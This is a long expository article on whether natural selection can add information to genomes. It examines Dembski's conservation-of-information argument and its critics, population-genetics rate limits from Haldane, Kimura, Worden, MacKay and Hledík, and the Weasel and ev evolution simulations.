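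The definition is uncontroversial, since it restates a ratio of probabilities in bits. Dembski and Marks accept that hill-climbing, which means moving repeatedly to a neighbour with a higher score, works well on smooth fitness functions. They count the smoothness as information about the problem. The argument against evolution also requires the claim that this information is at least as hard to find as the target was.

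### The search for a search

*The Conservation of Information* illustrates the claim with buried treasure. An island is too large to search by digging at random, but a map leads straight to the spot. Most conceivable maps are wrong, so whoever has the right one must have found it among the others, and Dembski argues that finding the map is at least as hard as finding the treasure.

The proof needs only Markov's inequality, a basic result about averages. Suppose we draw a search at random from some collection, and the success probabilities of the searches in the collection average p. Let s be the probability of drawing a search that succeeds with probability at least q. These good searches alone contribute at least s × q to the average. The others contribute zero or more, since probabilities are never negative. So s × q cannot exceed p, which gives

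s ≤ p/q

For the 20-toss key, p is 2^−20. For a search that succeeds half the time, q is 1/2, so the chance of drawing such a search is at most 2^−20 / 2^−1 = 2^−19. Drawing one therefore has a surprisal of at least 19 bits, which is at least as large as the search's active information, log2(q/p) = 19 bits.

The limit can be reached. If the 2^20 possible sequences are divided into 2^19 pairs, each pair can serve as a search that tosses a coin to choose between its two members. Only one pair contains the key. A blind choice of pair is right with probability 2^−19, and the coin then selects the key with probability 1/2. The overall probability is 2^−20, the same as guessing the key directly.

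Dembski's own 2006 proof deals with searches that always succeed, and he extends it to imperfect ones in a remark. He then applies the result to any higher-level process that found the good search, arguing that this process also needs an explanation and that the amount of information to explain does not decrease at any level. In his view, either an intelligence created the information or a mechanical process unfolded information that already existed.

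### Where the average comes from

The derivation is correct, but it assumes that the collection of searches has an average success probability of p. Dembski stipulates this because he wants the higher-level search to be random and no better on average than blind search. If the processes that actually produce fitness functions have a higher average r, the limit rises to r/q. The theorem provides no way of finding r. Setting nature's average at p assumes that natural conditions favour the target no more than chance would, which is what the two sides disagree about.

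Loose boulders in a valley tend to end up in the stream bed. If the bed covers 1/1,024 of the valley's area and the boulders always reach it, their movement has 10 bits of active information compared with landing anywhere at random. Few conceivable rules for where boulders stop would bring them to the stream bed so reliably. The actual rule comes from gravity and slopes, which produce the same result in valley after valley, and not from a draw among all conceivable rules.

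The theorem's effect also depends on whether the target stays fixed while the fitness function varies. Suppose we name one sequence in advance and then fill the envelope by tossing a coin. A filter that uses the envelope will lead to the named sequence for about one envelope in 2^20, as the theorem requires. If the target is instead whatever sequence the envelope contains, copying and keeping succeeds more than 99.9% of the time with every envelope, so the average success rate is close to 1 and the theorem hardly limits the search. Adaptation to drought is like the second case, since the dry conditions determine which plants count as successful. Dembski could answer that an eye or a rotary motor is a fixed target, because we can describe what it does without mentioning a particular environment. But then someone has to estimate how often environments reward the steps towards it, which is the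 same missing probability that specified complexity required.

Dembski and Marks wrote a later version of the theorem with Winston Ewert. In *Fitness surfaces and searches*, the biologist Felsenstein and the computer scientist English (2015) point out that this version defines a search as any probability distribution over outcomes. The collection of searches includes some that move towards lower fitness and some that ignore fitness altogether, so a process that moves towards higher fitness at all is already an unusual member. English had earlier formulated a "law of conservation of information" for optimisers, which Dembski and Marks cite in support of their own law.

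Their example is a DNA sequence of 1,000 bases, which has 3,000 neighbours that differ from it in one base. An imaginary organism starts at a random sequence, examines all its neighbours and moves to the fittest one if that is an improvement. The target is the fittest sequence of all. The organism is there within one move if it starts at the target or at any of the target's 3,000 neighbours, so its chance of success is 3,001 times that of a single random draw. This is true for any fitness function without ties, however irregular. The gain is log2 3,001 ≈ 11.6 bits of active information.

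Felsenstein and English take this to show that merely having different fitnesses makes evolution much better than blind search. That is true if blind search gets only one draw, but the organism has examined 3,001 sequences. Drawing 3,001 different sequences at random and keeping the fittest would give exactly the same chance. The same applies to English's simulations on "white noise" functions, in which every sequence has an unrelated random fitness. The climber typically stopped at a peak higher than 99.98% of all sequences. The best of about 5,000 random draws would usually be as high, and the climber examines 3,000 neighbours at every move. The no-free-lunch theorem applies fully to white noise, so the climber could not be expected to do better than the same number of different random draws.

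On the smoothest fitness functions, where every move brings the climber closer to the peak, it can reach the target in 49 moves from about 1.2 × 10^107 starting points. Its chance of success is therefore that many times the chance of a single random draw, a gain of about 356 bits. The climber examines roughly 147,000 sequences, and the same number of random draws would gain only about 17 bits. The remaining 339 or so bits depend on the shape of the fitness function.

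Felsenstein and English attribute smoothness to ordinary physics. On a white-noise function, every base interacts strongly with every other, so you can't predict the joint effect of two mutations from knowing that each is harmful alone. Real organisms are seldom like that, because physical interactions generally weaken with distance. Two harmful mutations together should usually do more harm than one, and two helpful ones more good. Felsenstein and English also deny that evolution has to find the best possible genome. A species survives if it is fit enough along the way, even if it remains on a minor peak.

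Their calculation also affects Wolpert's remark, in his review, that there would be "a major mystery" if a biological search had done better than all but a fraction of 10^−50 of the alternatives. The p/q limit implies that searches as good as the climber on the smoothest function make up at most about 10^−107 of the collection that Dembski, Ewert and Marks use. Yet the climber's success on a smooth slope is not mysterious. Rarity within a collection of mathematical possibilities needs explaining only if there is some reason to think that nature sampled from that collection.

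### The 2025 monograph and the source of regularity

In 2025 Dembski restated his case that searches only redistribute existing information, in *The Law of Conservation of Information*, a 58-page monograph in the journal BIO-Complexity. In announcing it, he compared this law to the second law of thermodynamics, which forbids certain processes but does not describe how anything comes about. He contrasted it with the chemist Leroy Cronin's assembly theory and the mineralogist Robert Hazen's proposed law of increasing functional information, which are both meant to explain how complex systems arise. He thinks Cronin and Hazen have identified the right problem but their solutions are on the wrong track.

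A law that total information never increases would not stop a genome from gaining information about its surroundings. Similarly, the second law of thermodynamics does not stop water from freezing in a cold pond, because the water can give up heat to its surroundings. To rule out such a gain in information, Dembski would have to show that the surroundings lack the information or that selection cannot pick it up.

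One example in the monograph concerns words that evolve by small changes of spelling, where every intermediate has to be a word. Dembski reports that an exhaustive computer search starting from "a" and using one standard word list could not reach "tofu", "obey" or "idol". The forum discussion *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, opened by Roy, quotes the example, and a participant there promptly reached "tofu" through "o", "of", "off" and "toff", a British word for an upper-class person. The outcome depends on which intermediates count as words, just as in biology it depends on which intermediate proteins function. Dembski's example shows that selection can get stuck when too few intermediates work, but the conservation law does not specify how many work in nature.

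The monograph also replies to the argument from physics. A participant in the discussion Roy started had made that argument years earlier. He complains that Dembski attributes to him the claim that all fitness functions are smooth, then refutes it by listing physical processes that are not. He had claimed only that many fitness functions are much smoother than white noise. His example is that a chemical reaction in his earwax has little effect on protein synthesis in his toenail. This weaker claim is enough to make the uniform average inapplicable, but it doesn't establish how smooth the route to a given structure was.

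Dembski can still ask why the world has laws that make fitness functions smooth. Häggström quotes a similar question from the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, who asked in 2000 where the good landscapes came from. Häggström answers that like causes tend to have like consequences, both in science and outside it. This makes the smoothness of fitness functions part of a much wider regularity, but it does not explain why there is any regularity. Felsenstein and English say that people who want to argue about the origin of physical laws should take it up with cosmologists.

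The question is legitimate, but anyone who asks it concedes most of what biologists claim for selection. If the laws of physics supply the active information, then selection operating under those laws can put information into genomes without further help. The blog post *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009) describes Dembski and Marks's picture as one in which the information lies in the shape of the fitness function and natural selection transfers it to the genotype. Its sequel, *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID ... or something else (part 2)* (2009), adds that this would need to happen only once, and that "just the laws of physics" could have done it as well as a designer. A designer who acted only by choosing the laws would leave the history of life as evolutionary biologists describe it. The argument would then be about why the universe suits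 evolution, and it could not be used to identify any organ that evolution failed to produce.

The sequel also quotes Dembski as saying that his results with Marks refute the Darwinian view that evolution generates information internally, "without any outside source". But the critics do not defend this view, because they count the environment as the source.

Measuring the laws themselves in bits would require a baseline distribution over possible laws. Dembski and Marks justify their uniform baseline by Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to prefer any of them. The result depends on which possibilities we list. The average chance of reaching the fittest of the DNA sequences is p if all outcome distributions are equally likely, but 3,001p if all orders of fitness are equally likely and the organism makes one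 uphill move. Nobody knows which possibilities to list for the laws of physics, and we have only one universe to observe.

Selection also needs more than smoothness. The clicks of a combination lock make the combination easier to discover but don't determine what it is. Similarly, the laws that make fitness functions smooth are the same in a desert and a swamp, so they alone cannot account for the differences between a cactus and a water lily. Those differences depend on local conditions, which have causes such as geology and weather. In the coin example, yesterday's tosses produced the key, and making them required no earlier information about it. Dembski's regress stops at those tosses, which were a chance event. Any other outcome would also have given the filter something to copy.

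### Levin's conservation theorem

The mathematician Leonid Levin proved a conservation theorem in the 1970s about what processing can and cannot do. It uses *algorithmic mutual information*, which is defined for individual strings without a baseline distribution. The information that a string x has about a string y is K(y) − K(y|x), the number of bits by which access to x shortens the shortest program that prints y.

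Suppose a program f turns x into f(x). Any program that prints y from f(x) can be changed to print y from x by running f first, which adds only the length of f and a constant. So f(x) can have more information about y than x has by at most about the length of f. This is the single-string counterpart of the data processing inequality. f could print y by containing a copy of it, but then f would have to be about as long as y's shortest description.

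Random coin tosses help very little. For a given y, 2^(information about y), averaged over all the strings a coin might produce, stays below a fixed constant. Markov's inequality, used as in the search for a search, then gives the 2^−d limit on chance gains that Grünwald and Vitányi state. Here, however, the bound on the average follows from the mathematics of short programs and does not have to be assumed.

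Selection differs from this kind of processing because its inputs include the environment as well as the old genome. These inputs contain all the information there is about the environment, so Levin's theorem allows the new genome to acquire up to all of it. If the key is a million fair coin tosses long, a machine that never opens the envelope will almost certainly end up with no more than a few dozen bits about it. The theorem allows a filter that does open the envelope to acquire all one million.

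## How does selection put information into genomes, and how fast?

Levin's theorem allows selection to move information from an environment into a genome, but it gives no rate. Population geneticists have calculated such rates since the 1950s. The simplest case is the spread of one useful variant through a population.

### The bits in one spreading allele

An *allele* is one of the alternative versions of a gene. Suppose one individual in 1,000 carries a useful allele, and it spreads until everyone carries it, which is called *fixation*. A neutral allele, one that neither helps nor harms, can also reach fixation through *genetic drift*, the random change in allele frequencies that occurs because luck affects how many offspring each individual leaves. Under drift alone, the probability of fixation equals the allele's starting frequency, since every copy has the same chance of becoming the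 ancestor of all later ones. If drift is the baseline distribution, fixation from a frequency of p0 therefore has a surprisal of −log2 p0 bits. For 1 in 1,000 that is 9.97 bits, and if selection makes fixation certain, selection has supplied all of them.

Counting generation by generation gives the same total. If only the best 1/n of the young survive to breed, an allele can become at most n times as common, and it reaches that limit only if all its carriers survive. The base-2 logarithm of its frequency therefore rises by at most log2 n per generation. A breeder who keeps the best half supplies at most one bit per generation and needs at least ten generations to fix the allele. One who keeps the best sixteenth supplies at most four bits per generation and needs at least three. The same limit applies to a developer who samples n answers from a language model and keeps the best one.

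Natural selection is usually much weaker. With a 1% advantage, the allele takes about 1,400 generations to go from 0.1% to 99.9% of the population, but fixation still amounts to 9.97 bits.

### Haldane's cost and Kimura's estimate

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1957 that the number of deaths needed to fix an allele does not depend on the strength of selection. Suppose that individuals without the allele run an extra risk s of dying before they breed. When the allele's frequency is p, a share s(1 − p) of the population dies for lack of it in each generation, and the frequency rises by about s(1 − p)p. Dividing the deaths by the rise gives 1/p, which does not contain s. Adding up 1/p as the frequency rises from p0 to 1 gives ln(1/p0), where ln is the natural logarithm. Fixing an allele that starts at 1 in 1,000 therefore takes ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 times as many deaths as the population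 has members, spread over more generations when selection is weaker.

Dividing 6.9 by ln 2 gives 9.97, the same number as before. Haldane's "cost of natural selection" is thus the information gained by fixing the allele. In *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, de Vladar and Barton (2011) attribute this observation to Motoo Kimura.

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic constitution would occur by chance. Dembski argues from the same quantity, surprisal, but Kimura used it to measure what selection had supplied. He started from Haldane's estimate that a species replaces one allele about every 300 generations. With further assumptions about dominance and harmful mutations, he calculated a cost of selection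 of 0.199 per generation in Haldane's units, or 0.29 bits. He estimated that higher animals had accumulated on the order of 10^8 bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began. At one generation a year, this rate would give 145 million bits, or about 18 megabytes.

### Is there a speed limit of about one bit?

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a limit he first derived in 1995 on how fast a species can gain information through selection. He counts only information that shows in the *phenotype*, the observable features of organisms. A species that changes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed gains one bit, and so does a species whose spread of body weights halves. If each pair has N offspring on average, the long-run gain is less than about log2(N/2) bits per generation, with or without sexual reproduction. This limit is one bit for four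 offspring per pair and three bits for sixteen, and it applies to all the organism's features combined.

Worden estimates that if animal brains gained a tenth of a bit per generation over 100 million generations, a brain can contain at most about 10 million bits of design. The human brain's rapid growth happened only in the last two million years, so he argues that at most a few percent of its design is new.

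The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999 and repeated it in a 2003 textbook. In his model, as Worden describes it, each individual has a genome of G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. In every generation the population doubles by reproduction and the fitter half survives. If the genomes start random, the number of good bits averages G/2 with a standard deviation of √G/2. The fitter half lies about 0.8 standard deviations above the average, so the first round of selection raises the average by about 0.4√G good bits, or about 4,000 for a genome of 10^8 bits.

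An asexual population can't sustain this rate. The survivors' offspring are copies of their parents, so within a few generations everyone descends from a few of the best genomes, and further progress depends on new mutations. MacKay found that such a population gains up to roughly one bit per generation. With sex, each child mixes the bits of two parents. This *recombination* restores most of the spread in fitness, so selection can add on the order of √G bits again in the next generation.

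Good bits and bits of information are different units. The first round raises the share of good bits at each site from 50% to about 50.004%. The resulting KL divergence from fair coin tosses is only about 0.46 bits over the whole genome, which is within the limit of one bit for keeping half. But the divergence grows with the square of the shift, so later rounds contribute more. A population large enough not to lose good bits by accident fills all 10^8 sites with good bits in roughly 20,000 generations. That averages 5,000 bits of information per generation, so MacKay's model does break Worden's limit.

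MacKay attributed the disagreement to the two models' different assumptions about fitness. In Worden's model, an individual's genotype fixes its probability of having children, whatever its competitors are like. If every bad allele independently kills a fixed share of its carriers, selection against a thousand alleles needs a thousand sets of deaths. In MacKay's model, individuals compete for a limited number of places and the effects of their alleles add up, so a single death can select against all the bad alleles the loser carried.

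Worden calls competition a red herring and disputes the assumption that genetic effects add up. The way a protein folds is not a sum of contributions from its amino acids. The contributions of enzymes in a metabolic cycle at best multiply, since one that fails completely stops the whole cycle. He also says that MacKay does not define any information that biologists could observe, because nobody can look at a genome and tell its good bits from its bad ones.

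Worden also works through an example in which a new sense organ needs 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. It can't arise in one step, because the odds are about 10^12 to one against, so it evolves in ten stages of four bits, each worth 2%. At each stage, one individual in 16 has the right combination by chance, and this combination takes about 130 generations to reach half the population. The ten stages take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden cannot think of any way for sex to speed this up.

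There is one if each stage is useful without the others. All ten improvements can then spread at the same time in different families, and recombination brings them together, so the process takes little longer than one stage. Without sex, families with different improvements compete until one of them acquires the others' mutations independently. Worden's figure therefore depends on each stage being useless until the one before it is in place. His point about products is also weaker than it looks, because survival in MacKay's model depends only on how individuals rank, and a product of positive factors ranks them in the same order as the sum of the factors' logarithms.

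His objection does apply to alleles that help in some genetic backgrounds and harm in others, such as many changes within a protein. For other traits, the additive model is a fair approximation. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, note that genome-wide association studies, which look for links between traits and DNA variants in many individuals, commonly find many variants with small effects.

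### A bound that grows with the population

Hledík and colleagues also derive a more general limit. They imagine evolution running many times with selection and many times without it, under otherwise identical conditions, and define the accumulated information as the KL divergence between the two distributions of outcomes. The outcome can be the mix of genotypes in the whole population, the genotype of one individual, or its phenotype. The divergence for the mix is at least as large as for the genotype, which is at least as large as for the phenotype, so a limit on the divergence for the mix also applies to the other two.

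The limit depends on a cost C, which measures how far selection's choice of parents differs from a random draw:

C = Σ x × w × log2 w

The sum runs over all genotypes, x is the frequency of a genotype, and w is its fitness relative to the population's average. If only the fitter half breed, they have w = 2 and C is one bit. Hledík and colleagues prove that the information in the mix grows by at most kNC bits per generation, with C averaged over the runs. N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual species in which selection acts on both parents.

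Kimura's and Worden's limits did not contain the factor N. An example shows where it comes from. A new allele with a single copy in a population of N = 100 has a 1% chance of being fixed by drift. If only its carrier may breed, the allele is fixed in one generation, which yields log2 100 ≈ 6.6 bits at a cost of 6.6, or one bit per unit of cost. Weak selection that raises the probability of fixation from 1% to 5% yields only 0.06 bits, but at a much lower cost per bit. As selection gets weaker, the yield approaches N bits per unit of cost.

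The reason is that strong selection also changes the path the population takes to get there. Drift alone would hardly ever fix an allele in one generation, so selection has to force that path too, even though the path leaves no trace in the final genome. Earlier calculations ignored drift, and Hledík and colleagues say this is why the limits came out so strict.

MacKay's result falls within the new limit. In a sexual population of 10,000 in which the better half breed, the limit is 20,000 bits per generation, and his model requires 5,000. For people, Hledík and colleagues assume an effective population of 10,000 and a modest selection strength of 0.03 bits, which gives a limit of 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations that is 6 × 10^8 bits, a tenth of what the human genome could hold. They think it unlikely that selection achieved this, because some of it was probably strong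 and inefficient, and because changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains. The limit is only an upper bound, but it removes the argument that selection could not have supplied more than about a bit per generation.

### What mutation erases

The copying errors that supply variation also destroy information. In the coin example, a copy of the key with 10% errors carries 10.6 of the key's 20 bits. Copying that copy at the same error rate raises the errors to 18% and leaves only about 6.4 bits. Selection must therefore continue just to preserve the information already in a genome.

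One argument limits how much information selection can preserve. Every harmful mutation must eventually disappear because some individual fails to reproduce. Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives a mammalian copying error rate of about 10^−8 per base per generation. A hundred million meaningful bases would thus suffer about one error per generation, and removing it would require one individual to fail to reproduce. According to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, he concludes that mammals can maintain at most about 10^8 bases, or 25 megabytes. The summary traces the essential idea back to Kimura or even R. A. Fisher.

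This ceiling is on the order of 1/μ sites, where μ is the mutation rate per site. It applies to asexual species. Sex can raise it, because recombination brings several harmful mutations together in one individual, whose death removes them all. De Vladar and Barton give a maximum of 1/μ^2 sites for sexual species with free recombination.

Hledík and colleagues again find that weak selection is the most efficient. Strong selection on a site with two alleles maintains almost one full bit, but because it has to remove every harmful mutation as it arises, it maintains only about 0.69/μ bits per unit of cost. Weak selection makes the better allele somewhat more common and can maintain up to about N/μ bits per unit of cost. In one of their simulations, 40 individuals have 1,000 sites each, and every good allele raises fitness by 1%. Selection keeps the good allele at about two-thirds of the sites.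 This maintains 0.088 bits per site, or 88 bits across the genome, at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation. The cost per bit would be about fifty times as high under strong selection.

For typical species N/μ is much larger than the genome, so Hledík and colleagues expect other factors to set the actual limit, such as interactions between sites and the physical linkage of genes on a chromosome. They have not found a general bound on maintaining information to match their bound on accumulating it. The 25 megabytes are therefore not a firm limit for mammals, and nobody has calculated a reliable one.

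### Counting sites under selection

The measures so far compare evolution with and without selection, which requires a model of what drift and mutation alone would have done. In 2000, Adami and Nicolas Cerf proposed a measure called *physical complexity*, which one can estimate from the current population. In *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014), Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami apply it to self-copying computer programs. They define it as the entropy that genomes would have if every sequence were equally likely, minus the entropy of the sequences that function in the given environment.

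Researchers usually estimate the information in a genome one site at a time. A site in DNA can hold any of four bases, so its maximum entropy is two bits. The site counts for two bits if everyone has the same base there, one bit if two bases are equally common, and none if all four are equally common. The method amounts to counting the sites under *purifying selection*, where changes tend to lower fitness. Peck and Waxman apply this reasoning to people for the sake of argument. A human genome takes up about 700 megabytes, and at least 7% of it is under purifying selection, which comes to 49 megabytes, or the text of about 80 books.

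They then argue against trusting such figures. One reason is that an environment can change suddenly while the genomes stay the same for many generations. The count then stays high, although the genomes may now contain little information about what survival requires. Another is that a better allele increases the variation at its site while it spreads, so the count falls just as the population is adapting.

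Their main objection uses the *NK model*, which Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed in the 1980s to study interactions between genes. A population starts with one random genotype. Mutations arise one at a time, spreading if they raise fitness and disappearing if they lower it. Evolution stops at a *local optimum*, a genotype that any single change would make less fit. Peck and Waxman take a genome of five million sites, which is typical of bacteria, and compare two extreme fitness functions.

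If the sites do not interact, the best base at each site does not depend on the bases at the others. About a quarter of the sites start with the best base by chance, and selection corrects the remaining 3.75 million. The population ends with the fittest possible genome, whatever genome it started with.

If every site interacts with every other, the fitness function is the white noise on which English's climber got stuck. A random genotype has a 1 in 3L + 1 chance of being a local optimum, where L is the number of sites, so there is always one nearby. The population reaches one after about ln(3L − 1) beneficial mutations, or about 17 for five million sites. By then about one base in 300,000 has changed, and the rest of the sequence is as random as it was at the start. But any single change would now lower fitness, so every site is under purifying selection, and the site count gives 10 million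 bits for the genome.

Peck and Waxman measure how much information a genome contains about the fitness function by treating selection as a way of sending messages. A sender picks a fitness function, lets a population evolve under it from a random start, and gives one of the resulting organisms to a receiver, who reads the message off its genome. Without interactions, the sender can produce any of the 4^L possible genomes, so each can stand for a different message. With maximal interaction, the sender can't predict which of the many local optima the population will reach, so all of them have to stand for the same message. This leaves only about 3L + 1 possible messages, which for L = 5,000,000 is log2 15,000,001 ≈ 24 bits.

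| Genome of 5 million sites | No interaction | Maximal interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Local optima | 1 | More than 10^3,000,000 |
| Sites changed before evolution stops | About 3,750,000 | About 17 |
| Site count (bits) | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Message that selection can transmit (bits) | 10,000,000 | About 24 |

Peck and Waxman make the same complaint about the KL divergence that Hledík and colleagues use. Whether they are right depends on how the imagined runs of evolution begin. If all runs begin with the same genotype and last long enough for drift without selection to scramble it completely, the selected populations will still be near their starting point, and the divergence approaches 10 million bits. Nearly all of these bits describe the ancestor's random sequence, which purifying selection has preserved. If each run begins with its own random genotype, the final genomes are spread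 over an enormous number of local optima. The divergence is then at least 24 bits and at most a few hundred, because about 17 changes cannot concentrate the genomes any further.

Similarly, Adami's definition still holds. Mirmomeni and colleagues say that the entropy should in principle cover all sequences that function in the environment, not only those in one population. If every local optimum counts as functional, the definition also gives about 24 bits. So the mistake is estimating the entropy from a single population with a common ancestor.

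### Reproductive information

Peck and Waxman propose a measure that ranks organisms by fitness. They list all the possible types of organism, Ω in number, and an equal number of binary code words in order of length: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. Someone who knows nothing about selection would assign the words to the types at random. Someone who knows the fitness function, and expects selection to favour fit types, would give the shortest words to the fittest. The *reproductive information* of an organism is the average length of its word under random assignment minus its average length when fitter types get shorter words. They prove that it always lies within four bits of

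log2(Ω/Q)

where Q is the number of types that are at least as fit as the organism, including its own.

In the coin example, Ω is 2^20 and fitness is the number of matches with the key. Code words for that many types average 18 bits, and the complete match gets a one-bit word, so its reproductive information is 17 bits. The approximation gives 20 bits. For a sequence with 17 matches, Q is 1,351 and the approximation gives 9.6 bits. For a sequence with 3 matches, the approximation gives almost zero, whereas mutual information was 8.3 bits whether the machine kept the best match or the worst.

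The measure also works with maximal interaction, where the fitnesses of neighbouring genotypes are unrelated random numbers. A local optimum is fitter than all 15 million of its neighbours, so it is typically in about the top 15-millionth of all genotypes, which is again about 24 bits. Other researchers had already used log2(Ω/Q). The biochemist Jack Szostak introduced a more general version in 2003 as *functional information*, and Adami, Ofria and Collier described a similar quantity in an appendix.

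Reproductive information is hard to measure because it requires ranking all possible genotypes, and ten sites alone have more than a million combinations. Peck and Waxman suggest ranking phenotypes instead, for instance by calculating how a plant's height affects the spread of its seeds. But the result then depends on the scale, because equal steps of height divide plants into different types than equal steps of the square root of height. They propose a standard scale for single traits but have not yet extended it to several traits at once. The measure also ignores history, so an organism that became fit by luck would score as high as one shaped by selection, although luck cannot plausibly explain the large scores they expect of living things.

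### How much of it is about the environment?

Peck and Waxman object to Kimura's −log2 p0 as well. With only two possible alleles, knowing which one became fixed answers one yes-or-no question about the environment, so it can provide at most one bit. But Kimura's formula gives about 10 bits if the allele started at a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and about 20 bits if it started at 1 in a million.

Both figures can be right because they measure different quantities. Suppose that half of all environments favour allele A and half favour allele B, that A starts at a frequency of 1 in 1,000 everywhere, and that selection always fixes the favoured allele. The surprisal of the outcome under drift is 9.97 bits where A wins and almost zero where B wins, for an average of 4.98 bits. One of those bits is mutual information between genome and environment. The other 3.98 bits measure how much more often A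 wins across all environments than it would by drift. An average divergence of this kind always equals the mutual information plus a non-negative remainder. The bound of Hledík and colleagues therefore also limits how fast genomes can gain information about their environment, as long as the baseline is the same in every environment.

The message-sending example shows that selection over random variation can create specified information, at least when sites do not interact. The genome begins as a random sequence, mutation is blind, and the final genome is whichever of 4^5,000,000 sequences the environment favours. The environment fixed that sequence in advance, so it is an independent specification, and selection has put 10 million bits about it into the genome. The sender need not be intelligent, because any process that picked the fitness function would have the same effect on the genome.

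The same process produces only 24 bits when every site interacts with every other, so the amount in a real genome depends on how strongly its sites interact. Interactions are common in nature, but similar genomes are much closer in fitness than they would be if all their sites interacted. Peck and Waxman expect typical organisms to have thousands of bits of reproductive information or more, though nobody has yet measured it for a whole organism.

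## What have experiments with evolving programs shown?

Researchers can rerun the history of evolving computer programs with selection switched off, which is impossible with a living species, and can record every mutation. Three programs have been central to the dispute. Richard Dawkins's Weasel stores the finished answer and compares every attempt with it. Thomas Schneider's ev stores a list of positions in a genome where a protein should bind, but not the sequences that would make it bind there. Avida stores neither kind of answer and rewards programs for completing certain tasks, whatever method they use. Dembski, Marks and their co-authors argue that in each case the programmer put in the information that evolution seemed to produce.

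### Weasel

Dawkins described the Weasel program in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) to show how cumulative selection differs from a single random draw. The target is a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL", which has 28 characters from an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. If each character is drawn uniformly at random, the line's surprisal is 28 × log2 27 ≈ 133 bits, so producing it by chance would take about 1.2 × 10^40 attempts on average.

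The program starts with a random phrase and makes many copies of it with occasional errors. It keeps the copy that matches the target at the most positions, then copies that one. Dawkins did not give the number of copies or the error rate, so let's assume 100 copies and a 5% chance that a random symbol replaces any given character.

Suppose the current phrase has 20 correct characters. A typical copy differs from it in one or two places, and about 63% of copies lose at least one correct character. Only about one copy in 180 gains a correct character without losing any, but the program needs just one such copy to improve, and with 100 copies it finds one in about 42% of generations. In the other generations, at least one copy almost certainly still has 20 correct characters, so the score hardly ever falls. Progress slows towards the end, and the last character takes about 21 generations because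 a copy has to fix it without changing the other 27. The whole search takes around 80 generations, or 8,000 copies.

Drawing 8,000 random phrases would supply log2 8,000 ≈ 13 of the 133 bits. The other 120 come from the score, which measures each phrase's distance from the stored target. Someone who saw only the scores could work out the target without any evolution, by changing one character at a time. If the score rises, the new character is right, and if it falls, the old one was. This never takes more than about 700 scores.

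Dembski and Marks, citing Dawkins's book, analyse the phrase as a "partitioned search". In their version, the program keeps each correct letter fixed and redraws only the wrong ones. Their formula gives an even chance of finishing after 98 phrases. Dawkins describes no such rule, and selection on whole phrases could not apply it, because a total score does not show which letters are right. The fixed-letter version extracts about 1.4 bits per phrase tried, whereas ordinary selection with the figures above extracts about 0.017. Their analysis therefore greatly overstates Weasel's efficiency, but their main point doesn't depend on that efficiency, since both versions need the stored phrase.

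Dawkins conceded in the book that the model is misleading, because it selects phrases in each generation by their resemblance to a distant target, and evolution has no long-term goal. Weasel shows how much faster cumulative selection is than blind guessing when partial matches count. It cannot show that selection finds a solution nobody had, because the experimenter supplied the solution at the start.

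### ev

Proteins control many genes by attaching to short stretches of DNA called *binding sites*. Such a protein has to tell its own sites apart from the rest of the genome. Schneider (2000), in *Evolution of biological information*, tested whether mutation and selection would give binding sites the amount of information this requires. If 16 of a genome's 256 positions are sites, narrowing the positions down to the sites takes log2(256/16) = 4 bits. The predicted amount depends only on the size of the genome and the number of sites.

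Schneider measured the information actually present by applying the site count to the 16 binding sites of one genome, comparing the sites with one another instead of comparing individuals. Each site is six bases wide and each base can hold at most two bits, so a site can hold up to 12 bits.

The population consists of 64 organisms with random starting genomes. Part of each genome encodes a recogniser that stands in for the protein. The recogniser has a threshold and 24 weights, one for each of the four bases at each of the six positions. The program slides it along the genome and adds up the weights for the six bases it covers. If the sum exceeds the threshold, the protein binds there. At the start of a run, the program sets the 16 places where binding is useful, and these stay fixed. An organism makes a mistake whenever its protein misses one of these places or binds anywhere else. In each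 generation, copies of the half with the fewest mistakes replace the other half, and every organism receives one random mutation.

After 704 generations an organism made no mistakes. The information per site started near zero and fluctuated around the predicted 4 bits from generation 1,000 to 2,000. The total for all 16 sites was 64 bits, or one bit every 11 generations, well below even Worden's strict limit of one bit per generation for a population in which half survive. When Schneider switched selection off and let mutation continue, the information decayed back to zero with a half-life of 61 generations. The recogniser worked the same way with or without selection, so its design alone cannot explain the gain.

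Montañez, Ewert and colleagues (2010), in *A Vivisection of the ev Computer Organism*, attribute ev's success to five sources of active information, which measures how far a search beats blind search. The sources are the recogniser's structure, the count of mistakes, the number of tries, the retention of fitter mutants and a suitable mutation rate.

The recogniser's structure matters. A random threshold is often so high or so low that the protein binds almost nowhere or almost everywhere. In ten million random genomes, about 0.15% produced no binding at all, whereas tossing a coin for each of 256 positions would do so on average once in 2^256 tries. This helps evolution when useful sites are sparse. From similar counts, Montañez and colleagues estimate that a random genome gets a given set of 16 sites right with a probability of at least about 2^−90. Compared with coin tosses, the structure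 therefore supplies at least about 256 − 90 = 166 bits. When they used a coin toss to decide whether each position in half of the genome was a binding site, the share of runs that succeeded within 100,000 tries fell from 91% to 5%.

But coin tosses are a strange baseline for a protein, because a protein binds to the same sequence wherever it occurs. Real binding sites are also sparse, since by Schneider's count the bacterium *E. coli* has about 4,000 genes in 4.6 million base pairs. The recogniser's structure is therefore a physical regularity, like the smoothness of fitness functions, and it still leaves up to 90 bits to find. The successful runs examined about 64,000 genomes on average, and drawing that many at random would supply 16 bits. The remaining 74 or so come from counting each organism's mistakes and keeping the organisms that make fewer.

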